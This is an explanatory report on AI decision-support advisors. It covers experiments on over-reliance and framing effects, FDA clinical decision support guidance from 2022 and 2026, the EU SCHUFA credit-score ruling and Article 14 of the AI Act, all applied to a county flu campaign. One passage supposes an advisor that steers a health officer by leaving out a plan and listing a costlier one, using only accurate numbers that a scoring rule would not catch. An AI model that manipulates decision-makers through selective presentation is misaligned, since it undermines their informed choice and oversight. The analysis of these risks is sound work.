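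The advisor's table may push the officer toward one plan even though the advisor never recommends one. Miller warned that giving people probabilities for several options may make them fixate on the most likely one, much as a recommendation does.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether seeing probabilities for every option helps people catch an AI's mistakes. The AI was right 60% of the time, and each group had 20 people. When the AI was wrong on visual puzzles, people who saw its answer and probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who saw its answer and a written explanation. The differences between the groups were not quite significant. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people who read written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with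 47% for people who saw probabilities and 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Probabilities do not reliably protect people from bad advice, and the best format seems to depend on whether people can check the reasoning for themselves.

The order in which people see information also matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. After reading the product description, participants saw either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary and chose positive or negative reviews. Participants rated the product after each step.

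The summaries changed people's opinions even though they recommended nothing. The researchers' model implies an average shift toward the summary of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when the summary came before the reviews, and 0.4 points when it came after. Negative summaries that came first had the largest effect, about 1.5 points. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary.

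Many participants did not realize how much the summaries had affected them. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews only 16% of the time, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did about 28% of the time. A warning to distrust AI might not help much, since these people already said they preferred the reviews. The summaries were more one-sided than real ones, and nobody spent any money, so the effect on a health officer could be smaller. Still, an advisor's summary will probably influence her more if it appears above the reports from past campaigns than if she reads the reports first.

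Which plans an advisor shows may matter even more than their order. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that showing people an alternative to the AI's suggestion did not reduce over-reliance. The researchers suspect this was because the alternative was even worse whenever the suggestion was wrong.

An advisor could steer the officer in this way using only accurate numbers. If it left out the reminders, at $40 per extra vaccination, and listed a door-to-door campaign at $120 instead, the clinics would look cheap at $71. A proper scoring rule would not detect the omission, because it scores only the probabilities the advisor states. Describing one plan in more detail than the others could have a similar effect, since people tend to believe longer explanations more.

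The officer has the most control over the list if her own staff writes it. If the advisor suggests plans or removes any, it should show her everything it removed and why, as it did with the television campaign. She would then have more to read, and could miss the good plans among many hopeless ones. The order of the plans is easier to deal with, because the software can shuffle the rows each time she opens the table.

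The test suggested earlier for comparing displays could also measure these effects if half of the health officers saw clinics listed first and the rest saw reminders first. If 60% of officers choose clinics when clinics are listed first and 45% do when clinics are listed last, the order is changing about 15 decisions in every 100. Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of leaving out a plan or describing one at greater length.

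## Where law separates advice from decisions

Which laws apply to software can depend on whether it informs people or decides for them. US medical regulators and the EU's highest court have drawn this distinction differently.

### The US criteria for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker of a device may need FDA's permission before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that supports medical decisions. Under the U.S. Code, such software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

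1. **Input:** It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. **Medical information:** It displays or analyzes information such as a patient's records or published studies.
3. **Recommendation:** It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. **Review:** It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

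The input and information criteria are about data, so a program that reads CT scans is a device however cautious the wording of its results. The recommendation and review criteria separate advising from deciding. FDA explains how it interprets them in guidance documents, which aren't binding but describe what the agency expects of developers.

Under FDA's September 2022 guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), software failed the recommendation criterion if it gave a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive." A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat passed, but a single selected treatment did not. FDA drew this distinction because of automation bias. It thought a doctor was more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information.

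In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a webinar on the guidance, officials said that a list didn't need a minimum number of options. When a caller asked about a recommendation to do nothing, an official replied that, on its own, it sounded like a specific directive. Software that found no record of a patient's flu shot and suggested considering one would probably be exempt.

Under the 2022 guidance, a risk score, or the probability that a patient has or will develop a disease, also counted as a specific output. Software that estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack within ten years at 12% could therefore be a device, while software that ranked five drugs for her could be exempt. A forecasting advisor follows the opposite rule, since it states probabilities but doesn't rank the options. There is some logic to FDA's view, because a probability of disease is close to a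 diagnosis, and a doctor who sees only "12%" has no alternatives to compare. Under a separate policy, however, FDA already chose not to enforce device requirements for simple calculators in routine use, including risk scores from clinical guidelines.

### What changed in 2026

FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 6 and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. The guidance keeps the rule against a specific output or directive, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software still fails the recommendation criterion and that FDA could later decide to enforce the requirements.

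| Output for a doctor | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments | Exempt if it meets the other criteria | Same |
| One antibiotic, when no other is appropriate | Device | Device requirements not enforced |
| Risk of death within a year of a lung transplant | Device | Device requirements not enforced |
| Risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |

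The 24-hour forecast remains a device because the doctor may have to act before she can review its basis. In 2022, FDA counted urgency against software under both the recommendation and review criteria. In its main discussion, FDA now places urgency under the review criterion, though some of its examples still cite both. The relevant time is how long the doctor has to decide, which can differ from the period the forecast covers. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall held in March, an official said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still fall outside the device definition. Use in an intensive care unit doesn't automatically make software a device either.

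Small changes in wording can matter a great deal under the recommendation criterion, even when a doctor might do the same thing after reading either version. In the 2022 webinar, FDA classed software as a device if it used a diagnosis and biopsy results to identify a specific approved cancer drug. The 2026 guidance adds an example of exempt software that uses the same kinds of information to identify that a patient belongs to the group for which a specific drug is approved.

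The review criterion depends less on wording. FDA recommends that developers identify the software's intended users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language its method, its data and how well it performed in tests. The software should also tell the doctor when information about her patient is missing. Two of FDA's examples show that a ranked list isn't enough. A list of cancer drugs passes because the doctor can read the full studies behind it and see which ones best match her patient, while a list of depression treatments fails because it lets her do neither. Software built on a large language model can also pass if it lets the doctor review the basis for its recommendations.

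### The case for and against the change

The law firm Covington argues that the 2022 approach was hard to follow because it seemed to require a list even when only one option was appropriate. This gave developers a reason to pad their lists with options that no good doctor would choose. A padded list would have met the rule while giving the doctor worse information, though Covington doesn't cite a developer who submitted one. Another concern, shared by former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, was that developers would make their products less capable to avoid costly regulation, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

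Another law firm, Cooley, notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the only source FDA cites for its concern about automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace conference. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but later experiments have found substantial over-reliance on AI advice. Some also suggest that evidence for several real options can reduce over-reliance, and padding a list with bad options would not provide that evidence.

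The best argument against the change is that software may wrongly treat one option as the only appropriate one. Suppose a program recommends a single antibiotic in 1,000 cases, and in 50 of them another drug would have been better. The doctors in those 50 cases see the same kind of screen as in the other 950, with nothing to suggest an alternative. Covington notes that FDA hasn't explained how developers should decide whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger add that FDA made the change without asking for public comment, and that poorly tested risk scores can endanger patients.

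A program could instead show the doctor that one drug has a 95% chance of being the best choice and another has 3%. This would show the alternatives without padding the list. But under the 2022 guidance, a developer might have worried that adding probabilities would turn an exempt list into a device.

### When a credit score becomes a decision

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in its SCHUFA ruling of December 7, 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the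 decision.

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, come with safeguards, which can include the right to have a human review the decision. The law left open whether calculating a probability could itself be a decision.

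The court ruled that producing a credit score could itself count as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

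Under this ruling, whether a credit score counts as a decision or as advice depends on how heavily the bank relies on it. Suppose 100 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. The first bank refuses 98 of them without looking at anything else. At the second, staff examine each applicant's income and savings and approve 40. SCHUFA's score is probably a decision at the first bank but only advice at the second, even though SCHUFA did the same thing for both. The court didn't say how much a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision.

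Under the ruling, a company's duties depend on what its customers do, so it is hard for the company to know them in advance. The ruling also doesn't distinguish sensible reliance from blind reliance. A bank should rely heavily on a score that predicts repayment much better than its staff can. But the court was mainly concerned with whether people can find out why they were refused and challenge the result, and they need that protection even when the score is accurate.

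### Over-reliance in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article mentions over-reliance particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so leaving the final choice to a person doesn't exempt a system from the rule.

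Awareness may not be enough, since people in experiments often underestimate how much AI has influenced them. The power to override a system also helps little if a clerk has 30 seconds per case and must justify every disagreement. Another part of the Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

The Act lists high-risk uses, including most credit scoring. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, so a credit agency can't qualify by describing its score as preparatory work.

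Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

### Both tests applied to the health officer's advisor

FDA's review criterion concerns decisions about an individual patient, and the SCHUFA ruling protects people from automated decisions about them. Neither was written for a county choosing between mobile clinics and text reminders for its flu campaign. Congress separately exempted software for the administrative support of health care facilities, including "population health management." A county health department may not count as such a facility, but its flu campaign is much closer to that exemption than to diagnosing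 a patient.

The rules would matter more if the advisor also estimated each resident's risk of going to the hospital with flu. Suppose a nurse used these estimates to decide whom to call first. FDA would have treated the advisor as a device in 2022, but now it would probably not enforce the requirements if the nurse had time to review the basis for each estimate. If the advisor sent the estimates to residents, it would fail the recommendation criterion both in 2022 and now, because that criterion covers only advice to health care professionals. In Europe, the estimate itself could count as a decision if a county automatically refused home visits to everyone below a certain risk and losing a visit affected people seriously enough.

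Even where neither law applies, the officer can use the ideas behind them to check whether her advisor is still only advising. She can examine what the system displays, as under FDA's recommendation criterion (a form-based test), and how much people depend on it, as under the SCHUFA ruling (a reliance-based test). US law isn't purely form-based, because the review criterion also covers the reliance that the developer intends, which FDA judges mainly from the software's design and labeling.

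| Use of the advisor | Form-based test | Reliance-based test |
|---|---|---|
| The officer weighs the forecasts for several plans against the county's needs | Advice | Advice |
| The county board always funds the plan with the highest p50 | Advice | Decision |
| The advisor names one plan, which the officer checks and often rejects | Decision | Advice |
| A contractor's program automatically pays for the plan with the highest p50 | Advice | Decision |

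A county can apply the form-based test before buying the advisor, by looking at the screen. But the test can't detect that the board or the contractor's program has stopped using anything except the p50.

Resource caps also create a problem for this test. If the officer had only $100,000, she could afford the $40,000 reminders but not the $170,000 clinics, so the table would contain only one plan. Adding a hopeless poster campaign would make the table a list again without helping her. A better second row would be doing nothing, which costs nothing and adds no vaccinations. It is a real alternative, and including it would remind her that she doesn't have to spend the money.

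The reliance-based test is harder to apply because agreement with the advisor doesn't prove that it is making the decision. An officer who thinks carefully may still choose the plan with the highest p50 nine times out of ten. Checking whether her choice changes when her goal does would be more informative. Researchers could show 100 health officers the same forecasts for clinics and reminders, then ask half of them to choose the cheapest way to get at least 500 extra vaccinations and the other half the cheapest way to get at least 2,000. If 45 of the 50 officers in each group chose clinics, the advisor would effectively be making the decision. If 10 chose clinics in the first group and 45 in the second, the officers would still be deciding for themselves, even if they all fully believed the forecasts.
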